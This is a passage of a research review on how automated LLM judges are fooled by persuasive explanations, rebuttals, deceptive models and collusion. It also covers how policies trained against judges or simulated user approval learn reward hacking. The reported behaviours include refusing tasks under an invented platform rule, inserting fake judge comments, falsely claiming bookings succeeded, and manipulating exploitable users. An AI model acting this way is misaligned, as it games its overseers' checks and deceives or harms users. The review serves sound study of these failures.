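The false positive rates of the eight open models rose by about 20 points on average. Four of the six proprietary models had smaller rises, and the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted fewer wrong answers when given an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded about equally to any added text, while GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, GPT-5.6 Luna's false positive rate rose on a separate set of images, so its advantage may not be stable.

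### Conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect

To persuade a judge, an explanation has to support the answer it accompanies. When Cai and colleagues attached generic, analytical-sounding text to answers, judges became slightly stricter. When they attached an explanation written for another question, judges rejected 74.5% of the wrong answers and 54.0% of the right ones. The judges were therefore not simply rewarding extra text.

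Judges were often misled even when they had been confident that an answer was wrong. When a plausible explanation was added, they accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when shown no explanation. When generic text was added instead, they accepted only 10%, so random variation between prompts doesn't explain most of these reversals.

Knowing the answer helped the judges more. Cai and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions, about 93% of which the judges could answer themselves. The judges accepted 16% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 23% with a persuasive one, compared with 58% and 70% on the main set. Part of that gap may arise because deliberately wrong answers are easier to spot than natural ones, which also complicates tests with planted errors.

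Plain explanations raised the average false positive rate from 27.0% to 42.5% on a set of questions about objects in photographs. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer raised it further, to 49.7%. The box only pointed to something that was in the picture, but it made a wrong answer look better supported. Merging the answer and explanation into one continuous response also increased the effect, which is a concern because most policies produce output in that form.

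Cai and colleagues tried adding one sentence of advice to the judge's prompt. The most effective sentence told the judge to be conservative about accepting answers. It raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 25% relative to the rate without advice, averaged over ten judges. The rate rose by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B but fell by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

Another instruction, for the judge to work out its own answer first, increased the rejection of wrong answers by 13%. The prompt already contained the explanation, so this is a weaker safeguard than the one suggested for the human study, in which the judge answers before reading the argument.

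The proprietary judges also ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Cai and colleagues had kept only questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly with extended thinking, but at its lowest setting it answered only 59% of the main questions correctly when asked directly. With more reasoning, a judge would therefore have answered many more of them correctly. Explanations still raised ratings of wrong answers when the researchers asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, so extra reasoning may reduce the problem without removing it.

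### Arguments in conversation and side by side

The experiments so far gave a judge a finished text. Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that a judge is more vulnerable when it can receive a reply to its verdict. They had eight language models answer multiple-choice questions with written reasoning, then paired each model's answer with a conflicting argument from another model. The first answer was right in about half of the pairs.

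When a conflicting argument arrived as a user's reply, models adopted its answer 56.1% of the time. When they saw the same two arguments side by side and had to choose the more accurate one, they chose the conflicting argument 43.6% of the time. When the first answer was right, models abandoned it in an average of 45% of cases in conversation and 31% side by side. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 80% and 43%. Of the eight models, only GPT-4o mini abandoned more right answers in the side-by-side comparison.

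Models also gave up more wrong answers in conversation (66%) than in side-by-side comparison (56%). Side-by-side comparison still gave better results overall, because the extra right answers models lost in conversation outnumbered the extra wrong ones they corrected.

Rebuttals with more reasoning were more effective, even when their conclusions were wrong. But tone could matter more than reasoning. A casual, confident statement that the answer should be something else, with no argument, persuaded models 84.5% of the time, and 76% of the time when their original answer was right.

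In these experiments each model defended its own answer, which isn't quite the same as judging another model's output. The results are still a reason not to let a policy argue with a judge in one continuous conversation. A developer who wants the judge to consider an objection can present the original verdict and the objection as competing views in a new prompt.

### Models with instructions to deceive

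In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) let the deceptive model choose its own wrong answers. They ran copies of models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, instructing each copy either to answer informatively or to give false but highly convincing answers. Judges with 135 million to 7 billion parameters scored each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers then measured how well a higher score predicted that an answer came from an honest copy.

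LLM judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. For a deceptive model with 8 billion parameters, that means judges with 0.4 to 1.6 billion. Judges that small are weak at assessing almost anything, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the size gap from the effect of the judge's own size. None of the judges had more than 7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to a large judge facing an even larger deceptive model.

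The labels also record a model's instructions, not whether its answers were correct. An honest copy can make a mistake, and a deceptive one can fail to find a convincing falsehood, so a judge that scored correctness perfectly would still make some errors on this measure.

### Peer prediction

As an alternative to a judge's opinion, Qiu and colleagues adapted peer prediction, a method that economists designed to reward honest reports when nobody has the right answers. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps an observer predict what others will answer. The method works as follows:

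1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question.
2. One participant serves as the source and another as the target.
3. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's exact answer. It then estimates the probability again with the source's answer in view.
4. The source gains if its answer made the target's answer easier to predict, and loses if it made it harder.
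5. The procedure runs through every pair of participants, in both directions, and every expert.

The expert also sees a few earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how they tend to respond. It never sees an answer key. The total score of source $s$ is

$$S_s = \sum_{t \neq s} \sum_{j} \big[\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\big]$$

where $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the answers of the source and target, and $j$ runs over the experts.

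Suppose there are two honest participants, one deceptive participant and one expert. The expert initially gives each answer a probability of 0.3. Seeing an answer that agrees with the target's doubles this to 0.6, and seeing one that conflicts halves it to 0.15. A source therefore earns $\log 2 = 0.69$ for each target that agrees with it and loses 0.69 for each one that conflicts. Each honest participant agrees with one target and conflicts with the other, so it scores 0. The deceptive participant conflicts with both and scores −1.39. (Real answers run to hundreds of words and have tiny probabilities, but only the ratio between the two estimates affects the score.)

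The method rests on a theorem about incentives. It assumes that all participants and experts share prior beliefs about how everyone's answers relate, and that each participant privately arrives at an answer. Under these assumptions, if everyone else reports honestly, no participant can expect to score higher by misreporting their own answer. When everyone reports honestly, each participant's expected score is also at least as high as in any other stable arrangement.

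The proof uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. Under honest reporting, a source's expected score for each target is $I(A_s; A_t)$. If the source changes its answers by some rule $f$, the result cannot contain more information than the original:

$$I(f(A_s); A_t) \le I(A_s; A_t)$$

The theorem does not rule out a dishonest strategy scoring as well as honesty, because its two sides can be equal. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would be just as informative about each other and would earn the same scores.

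The theorem also compares what one participant earns by being honest with what the same participant would earn by deceiving. It doesn't guarantee that an honest participant will outscore a deceptive one in the same run. With only two participants and an expert whose probabilities are consistent, each participant helps predict the other equally well, so their scores are identical. Qiu and colleagues found that honest participants usually scored higher in groups of two, but this must be because real experts depart from the theory.

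Real models also have different beliefs. For this case Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is nearly optimal if there are enough participants ($n$) and experts ($m$):

$$\min(m, n) \ge \frac{16B}{\epsilon}\,\log\left(\frac{B}{\epsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers, and $B$ is the sum of two limits, one on how strongly one answer can bear on another and one on how far the models' expectations differ. With probability $1 - \delta$, a participant can then gain at most $\epsilon$ by deceiving. For a question with four options, with $B = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this guarantee requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts. Free-form answers would need far more. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its success is an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

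### Restoring truthfulness with a very small expert

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to reverse the damage without correct answers. Four copies of the original Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 on subjects from mathematics to law. SmolLM, a model with 135 million parameters, acted as the expert. The researchers used its peer prediction scores to form 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring ones.

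This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than the same training with scores from an LLM judge, even one with 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the expert. This shows that a weak model can provide a useful signal for training a much stronger one. But three of the four copies that wrote the answers were honest, so the scores only needed to favour the majority. The damaged model could also answer truthfully before its deceptive fine-tuning, and restoring that ability may be easier than teaching a new one.

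Smaller experts often worked better than larger ones. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A capable juror can mostly work out the answer alone, but a weak juror depends on the testimony, so the witness's honesty matters more. In the tests with prompted deception, peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size.

A larger expert could be harmful. In a separate test, the researchers measured the correlation between the scores and whether answers were actually correct:

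| Parameters in the judge or expert | LLM judge | Peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 360 million | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 billion | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 1 billion | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 billion | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| 7 billion | 0.24 | −0.16 |

Correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no label tend to be low, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute values. Peer prediction with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert performed about as well as a 3-billion-parameter LLM judge. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, higher-scoring answers were less likely to be correct. The juror comparison explains why a strong expert's scores would carry less information, but not why wrong answers would tend to score higher. Qiu and colleagues advise using a small set of questions with known answers to choose the expert, so in practice the method still needs some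 gold labels.

The correlation between average peer prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Collusion is the most serious limit, and the theorem does not cover it. If two of the three participants in the earlier example deceive in the same way, the scores reverse, so each deceptive participant gets 0 and the honest one gets −1.39. Qiu and colleagues saw this happen with a 7-billion-parameter expert, which rewarded deception when at least two of four participants were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter expert still favoured honesty when two of the four deceived, but the results were mixed when three did.

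### From instructed deception to learned habits

Qiu and colleagues also tested one model that nobody had told to deceive. They used peer prediction and LLM judges to compare the reading policy from Wen and colleagues' human study with ordinary Llama 2. Small experts again distinguished the two well. This is the closest any experiment in this section comes to a direct test, because the policy learned its behavior through RLHF.

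However, every answer from the RLHF-trained policy counted as deceptive and every answer from Llama 2 as honest, whether or not it was correct. The third condition is therefore missing. A method could do well by recognising the policy's style, and the scores don't measure the share of wrong answers that a judge would accept. The dispute over the policy's training on shortened stories applies here too.

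Cai and colleagues' results with plain explanations are probably a better guide to unintended sophistry than their results with persuasive ones, because the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes and nobody told the model to mislead when it justified them. The judges accepted about 26% of wrong answers with an explanation borrowed from another question, but 70% with a plain explanation written for the answer. In the human study, RLHF made the reading policy's arguments more relevant and coherent, and that alone could plausibly raise a judge's false positive rate. The increase would be smaller than the gap between 26% and 70%, because a policy's own arguments before RLHF would already be far more relevant than the borrowed ones.

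The error rates don't apply to answers learned through RLHF. Researchers choose which appeals to test, and training on human approval is unlikely to teach a model to compliment an LLM judge. RLHF can favour any habit that people approve of, including ones nobody has named. A judge's error rate on a trained policy's answers could therefore be higher or lower than its error rate on the 41 techniques.

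The fixed-answer design could directly measure how RLHF affects the persuasiveness of a policy's explanations. Researchers would take a question to which the policy gives the same wrong answer before and after RLHF, and show a judge that answer with each version's explanation. Any difference in acceptance would come from how training changed the explanation.

Peer prediction also struggles with unintended sophistry, because its theorem defines honesty as reporting the answer that a model privately reached. A model that sincerely reaches a wrong answer and argues for it well is honest in this sense, so the theorem does not imply that it would gain by changing its answer. Collusion also doesn't require models to conspire. If developers train several models on the approval of similar people, the models may learn the same persuasive errors, and each model's answer would then help the expert predict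 the others'.

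## Models trained against an automated judge

A policy trained on a judge's scores gets feedback on every answer, so it can find weaknesses in the judge that no researcher thought to test. Experiments with such policies meet the first condition for a direct test, because the policy learns its outputs in training, but not the second, because the reward comes from a model rather than human approval.

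### Judges trained to imitate a larger judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied requests with no checkable answer, such as essays and advice. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it.

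Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. They then practised scoring with a reward of

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the reference judge's score and $\hat{s}$ the smaller judge's.

The researchers trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges, for up to 1,200 steps. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. During training, the judge that supplied the reward and the reference judge both scored each policy's responses to 1,000 held-out requests.

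Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then collapsed, much like the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A drift penalty, tested at four strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge, didn't prevent it either.

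Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges earned high scores from both their training judge and the reference judge. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. A developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

### High scores for refusing the task

The responses were useless. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to succeed, the Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused. Its response claimed that a platform policy prohibited writing text, marked itself as finished, and then added comments that praised the refusal and described the invented policy in detail. Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 of the policy's responses by hand and found the same strategy throughout. The reference judge gave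 the response to the essay request a 9. Its reasoning treated the invented policy as real and described the response as having no adversarial content.

The judge's instructions already included a warning about responses written to get a high score, because the researchers had seen such responses in preliminary experiments. They tried several further changes, including rules aimed at this exact strategy, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

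The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's response with one from a baseline model. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored only 39.1% on a set of harder prompts, mostly about software and mathematics. The policies trained from the other two starting models scored lower on the benchmark.

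GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, and it comes from a different developer than the Qwen3 judge that supplied the reward. But the Qwen3 judge had been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b, which, like GPT-4.1, was made by OpenAI. The result shows that an exploit can carry over to an unseen judge with a different task format, but the two judges may have shared weaknesses from the start.

The study has no gold labels, so it can't provide a false positive rate, and it meets the fourth condition only loosely, by tracking a judge's scores during training. It also had no human evaluators. A person who asked for an essay and got a refusal would probably reject it, so the policy had likely exploited a weakness that people don't share. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automated verifiers, reports another weakness of this kind. Very short responses with no real content produced an average false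 positive rate of 80.6% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, but only 6.0% in OpenAI's o1.

### What made the difference between judges

Liu and colleagues varied how they trained the judges. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 fixed responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column describes how the reference judge scored the policies trained against each judge.

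| Training judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoned but learned from scores only | 85.1 | Did not stay high |
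| 8B, reasoned but learned from scores only | 86.0 | Did not stay high |
| 8B, imitated medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with low effort, worse than with high |
| 8B, imitated low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | Fell more severely than with medium effort |

The rubrics were scoring criteria that the reference judge generated for each request. They raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement to the highest figure in the table, but the policies still exploited that judge. Reasoning effort mattered more than rubrics. The low-effort judge generated an average of 43 tokens before giving a score, the medium-effort judge 200 and the high-effort judge 982.

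The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement but had very different effects. Liu and colleagues conclude that training an effective judge requires access to the reference judge's reasoning. Their results also fit a less favourable explanation, that a judge that copies this reasoning may copy the reference judge's weaknesses too, so whatever fools the copy also fools the original. Judges trained in other ways would have their own weaknesses, and exploiting those would not raise the reference judge's scores. The study didn't test this, but it would explain why training against the best imitators produced the responses that most successfully fooled the reference judge.

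Judges that compared two responses instead of scoring one produced the same pattern. The reasoning version agreed with the reference judge on 94.8% of fixed pairs and the non-reasoning version on 90.0%. A Llama policy trained with the reasoning version scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, almost level with o3. In the published example, the policy did attempt the task, but it also restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 marked down the other response for ignoring them.

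### Training on problems with known answers

Mathematics problems have known correct answers, which essays lack. Three studies from 2026 trained policies on such problems against a judge that had no access to the answers, and measured the judge's errors throughout training. The studies meet every condition except the second.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used the most capable models. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in a high-school olympiad qualifier, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when the reward was based on true correctness, so the judge's scores were useful at first. Accuracy then fell while reward continued to rise, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to correctness.

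The policy learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments written to look like the judge's own. About 90% of responses contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the same period and became more superficial. When the researchers turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its answer to 50 words, the policy exploited the judge sooner. Showing the judge two solutions to compare also sped up the exploitation.

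Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used much smaller models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table shows results for a policy with half a billion parameters, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training. Wang set each judge's cut-off so that the judge initially accepted 80% of the policy's right answers.

| Judge | AUROC before training | False positive rate, start → steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
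|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5% | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.4% | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 82.9% | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2% | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.9% | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.0% | 45% → 99% | 9% |

A change in which problems the policy got wrong doesn't explain the rises, since with the Qwen2.5 judges they were similar on 324 problems that the policies had failed in every attempt before training. When Wang rewarded true correctness instead, a larger policy (1.5 billion parameters) gained 5.4 points of accuracy, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. The judges therefore don't explain why the smaller policy failed to improve, though they do appear to have caused its losses.

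The accepted errors were quite different from the refusals in Liu and colleagues' study. Of 220 wrong answers that the judges accepted, 127 set the problem up incorrectly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. The Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted one solution that correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A hurried person might accept such answers too, though nobody has tested this.

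In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters judged its own answers to GSM8K problems and then trained on its verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Training the same model on true correctness caused no such inflation.

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the policy from reasoning before it answered. The effect of this choice follows from a simple identity. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false positive rate and $m$ its false alarm rate, the judge overstates accuracy by

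$$(1 - a)f - am$$

The judge can overstate the policy's true accuracy $a$ by at most $1 - a$, so the overstatement is small when the policy rarely makes mistakes, even if the judge's false positive rate is high. When Zhou let the policy reason, it solved 84% of a similar set of problems. After training, the judge overstated the policy's accuracy by only 9 points but still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

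### Do exploits transfer to other judges?

If each judge had its own weaknesses, a developer could train a policy with one and check it with another. Zhou tested this by giving the policy's answers to judges that had played no part in its training. These are the results for one of three training runs, the one in which the problem was mildest:

| Judge | False positive rate, before → after | False alarm rate, before → after |
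|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (supplied the reward) | 65% → 91% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% → 83% | 6% → 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 5% → 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 3% → 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 25% → 35% |
| Accepts only if Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% → 55% | 25% → 36% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training. The rise was largest within the Qwen3 family and smallest for Llama.

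After training, the three-judge panel failed mainly because each judge accepted most of the policy's wrong answers. Zhou attributes the failure to a blind spot that the judges share, but shared errors explain only part of it. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would still have accepted $0.91 \times 0.57 \times 0.92$, or 47%, of the trained policy's wrong answers, compared with the actual 55%. The gap was larger before training, when independent errors would have given 24% and the actual figure was 44%.

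With the panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three panel judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The false positive rate of the Qwen3 14B judge, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Wang found weaker transfer. To compare judges that started from different error rates, Wang used the fraction

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

where $f_0$ is the judge's initial false positive rate on the policy's wrong answers and $f$ its rate on the answers being tested. A value of 0 means no increase and 1 means that the judge accepts everything. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen2.5 judges and gave them to Llama 3.2 3B. For answers found against the 3- and 7-billion judges, $h$ was between 0.07 and 0.36. For those found against the 1.5-billion judge, it was 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other, so Llama accepted the second set less often than that policy's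 original wrong answers.

Llama was also the most resistant outside judge in Zhou's study, so the two sets of results are less contradictory than they appear. A judge from another model family probably catches some of what the training judge misses, but neither study supports relying on it to catch most of what is missed. How well an exploit transfers to other judges may also depend on its type. A fluent solution with a subtle mistake can mislead any judge that doesn't redo the work, whereas a trick that exploits one judge's quirks may not work on another.

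### Answering before judging

In Zhou's study, the judge, Qwen3 4B, accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers even when told to recompute each answer and reject it if unsure. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own final answer before comparing. It could solve 93% of the problems when working alone, so seeing the policy's answer had apparently biased its calculations.

The same idea worked as a training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the policy earned the reward only if its answer matched the judge's. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training, though the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

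This safeguard needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to match. On programming problems, it made a judge with 8 billion parameters overstate quality less, but it made one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, overstate quality more. In a replication with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved problems first had 2,048 tokens to work with and the ordinary judge had 256, so some of the first judge's advantage there may come from extra computation.

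Having the judge write its own answer first can also fail if the judge can see the response it is grading. Arena-Hard's instructions for the harder prompts include this step. In Liu and colleagues' published example, GPT-4.1 wrote its own answer but followed the false requirements that the policy had added to the request, and its answer matched the policy's. Hiding the response until the judge had committed to an answer would have prevented this.

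### Benchmark scores and results in training

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, close agreement with the reference judge on fixed test data did not ensure that a judge was safe to train against. All the judges did well on that data, and all but one in the table had an agreement score above 85. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but the policies trained against it collapsed. The policy trained against the reasoning judge avoided a collapse in its scores only by fooling the reference judge.

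This is partly because the test's 738 responses came from a pool of existing models, so they could hardly have included an elaborate refusal that the policy learned hundreds of steps into training.

Several other studies found a similar gap. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges had comparable scores on three benchmarks, but when each was used to train the same starting policy, the policy kept improving with one and declined sharply with the other. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how reward models ranked on three benchmarks with how the policies trained on them ranked, and found correlations between 0.03 and 0.37. These correlations are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be for a ranking of just six reward models, so none is clearly different from zero. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that judges that write out their verdicts on mathematical answers were easy to fool even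 after training for the task, so written reasoning is evidently not a dependable protection. Judges that only classify an answer were more robust, and a policy trained with one showed no reward hacking.

Some evidence points the other way. Across Wang's 12 judge-policy combinations, a higher initial AUROC was associated with a smaller rise in the false positive rate, as measured by $h$ (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that monitors with higher validation accuracy led to less reward hacking in programming, although accuracy was a worse predictor of the final performance of policies trained with realistic monitors.

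Wang measured AUROC on answers from the policy that was about to be trained, which probably made it more informative than a general benchmark, but it was still far from sufficient. Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B started with AUROCs within two points of each other, but their false positive rates ended between 76% and 89%. *RewardBench 2* advises developers doing RLHF to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own setup, rather than use the finished model.

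A more targeted test checks for specific exploits before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures how often a judge accepts each of several known tricks and how often the policy already produces them, since training can reinforce a trick only if the policy tries it and the judge rewards it. For one recent judge, the most successful trick worked on 1.5% of problems, and the researchers expected fewer than 0.17 rewarded attempts per training step, so they didn't run the training. Such an audit takes little compute, but it covers only tricks already listed. To catch a strategy like the invented policy, which took hundreds of steps to emerge, developers would also have to check fresh samples of the policy's outputs during training, either against gold labels or by having people read them.

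## Judges applied to models trained on user approval

The judges in the previous section supplied the training reward. In most of the experiments below, the reward is real or simulated user approval, and the judge either removes bad conversations from the training data or measures the policy's truthfulness before and after training.

These experiments come closest to a direct test. The policies learn their behaviour in training, which meets the first condition, and most of the experiments meet the second if simulated approval counts. Few meet the third, which requires gold labels that don't depend on a judge, and none meets the fourth, which requires reporting a judge's false positive rate before and after training.

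### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Chatbot users often rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives developers free training data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a policy learns from such ratings. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

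1. The policy talks to simulated users, in scenarios written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
2. A language model playing the user rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) makes the policy more likely to produce replies like the first group and less likely to produce replies like the second.

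| Setting | The user's situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a harmful habit and wants encouragement | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | To claim success, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
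| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The starting model behaved well in all of these scenarios except a few in the advice setting. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

Most of these harms are not factual errors. Encouraging a gambler is bad advice, and agreeing with a political opinion may involve no checkable claim. The closest case to a persuasive wrong answer is the booking setting, where the tool always failed, so any claim of a successful booking was false.

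Williams and colleagues used simulated users and made them easy to exploit. In the advice setting, for example, users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users reward bad behaviour. The main evidence from people is still the study by Wen and colleagues, which used paid evaluators.

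### Four ways to filter the training data

Williams and colleagues then added a judge, GPT-4o mini, to screen conversations before the policy learned from them. They tried four designs:

| Filter | What GPT-4o mini had to do | What happened to flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Say whether the policy's behaviour was harmful, given a generic prompt | Removed |
| Constitution | Say whether it was harmful, given a set of written principles | Removed |
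| Five-point | Rate the harm from 1 to 5 | Removed if the rating exceeded 2 |
| Negative training | The same as for the normal filter | Added to the thumbs-down examples |

The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no design worked best everywhere. The five-point scale and negative training each had some advantage, but combining them did not add the two advantages together.

In the booking setting, the filter failed even though GPT-4o mini was shown the tool's error message and told that the user could not see it. Its instructions also listed hiding an error as an example of deception. With the filter in place, the policy no longer learned to claim that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

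A filter can have this effect even if it catches every lie. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations the policy falsely claims success 300 times, steers the user away 50 times and admits the error 650 times. The filter removes all the lies and 10 of the steering conversations, leaving 690. If users prefer being steered away to hearing about an error, the top sixteenth (43 conversations) will contain all 40 remaining steering conversations and only 3 honest admissions. Steering therefore rises from 5% of the original conversations to 93% of the examples the policy learns to imitate.

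Steering may have been harder to catch because the tool's error message included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error. A reply that discouraged the user from booking was partly in line with that instruction, so a judge could reasonably have not flagged it.

### Overt and subtle harm

GPT-4o mini recognised overt harm fairly well. In therapy and politics, the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the policy's typical output, but in booking and advice, harmful behaviour was still common among those that passed.

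The difference makes sense because some harms are easier for a judge to notice than others. A reply that endorses stealing medicine to pay for lottery tickets is obviously harmful, but a remark about the weather looks harmless unless the judge connects it with the failed booking and asks why the policy made it. In the advice setting, the harm often lay in what the reply left out, so the judge had to compare the reply with what a good adviser would have said.

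A judge's verdict can also depend on the information it is given about the user. When GPT-4o mini measured harm in the therapy setting, it did not count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it was given a note that the user was gullible. Williams and colleagues estimate that without such notes the highest harm score a policy could get was about 85%, even if it encouraged every user.

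Detecting harmful conversations well didn't guarantee that the policy would behave well. In therapy and politics, the policy could learn to cause harm consistently even though it had trained only on borderline conversations that the filter classified as harmless. The highest-rated conversations that pass a filter tend to be the ones closest to being harmful, and a policy trained to produce more of them can start producing harmful ones.

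The filter did give a useful warning by removing a large share of conversations in most settings. A developer who used it to clean the data, but also treated a rising removal rate as a reason to stop training, would have noticed that something was wrong. This warning would be less useful for behaviour the judge rarely flags.

GPT-4o mini was both the filter and the judge for most of the reported behaviours, so the measurements may miss the same things the filter missed. The main exceptions are the user ratings and, in the advice setting, how often the simulated user took the harmful step, both of which came directly from the simulation.

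Shapira and colleagues propose using detection to penalise agreement with the user's belief. They derive a penalty just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained policy as little as possible. This avoids discarding whole conversations, but someone still has to identify which replies agree. The penalty also would not prevent a new behaviour such as steering users away from booking.

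### Harm aimed at 2% of users

In the first experiments, every user was exploitable. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also trained on a mix of exploitable users and users who rewarded good advice. Notes about each user's character gave clues to which kind they were. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the policy learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

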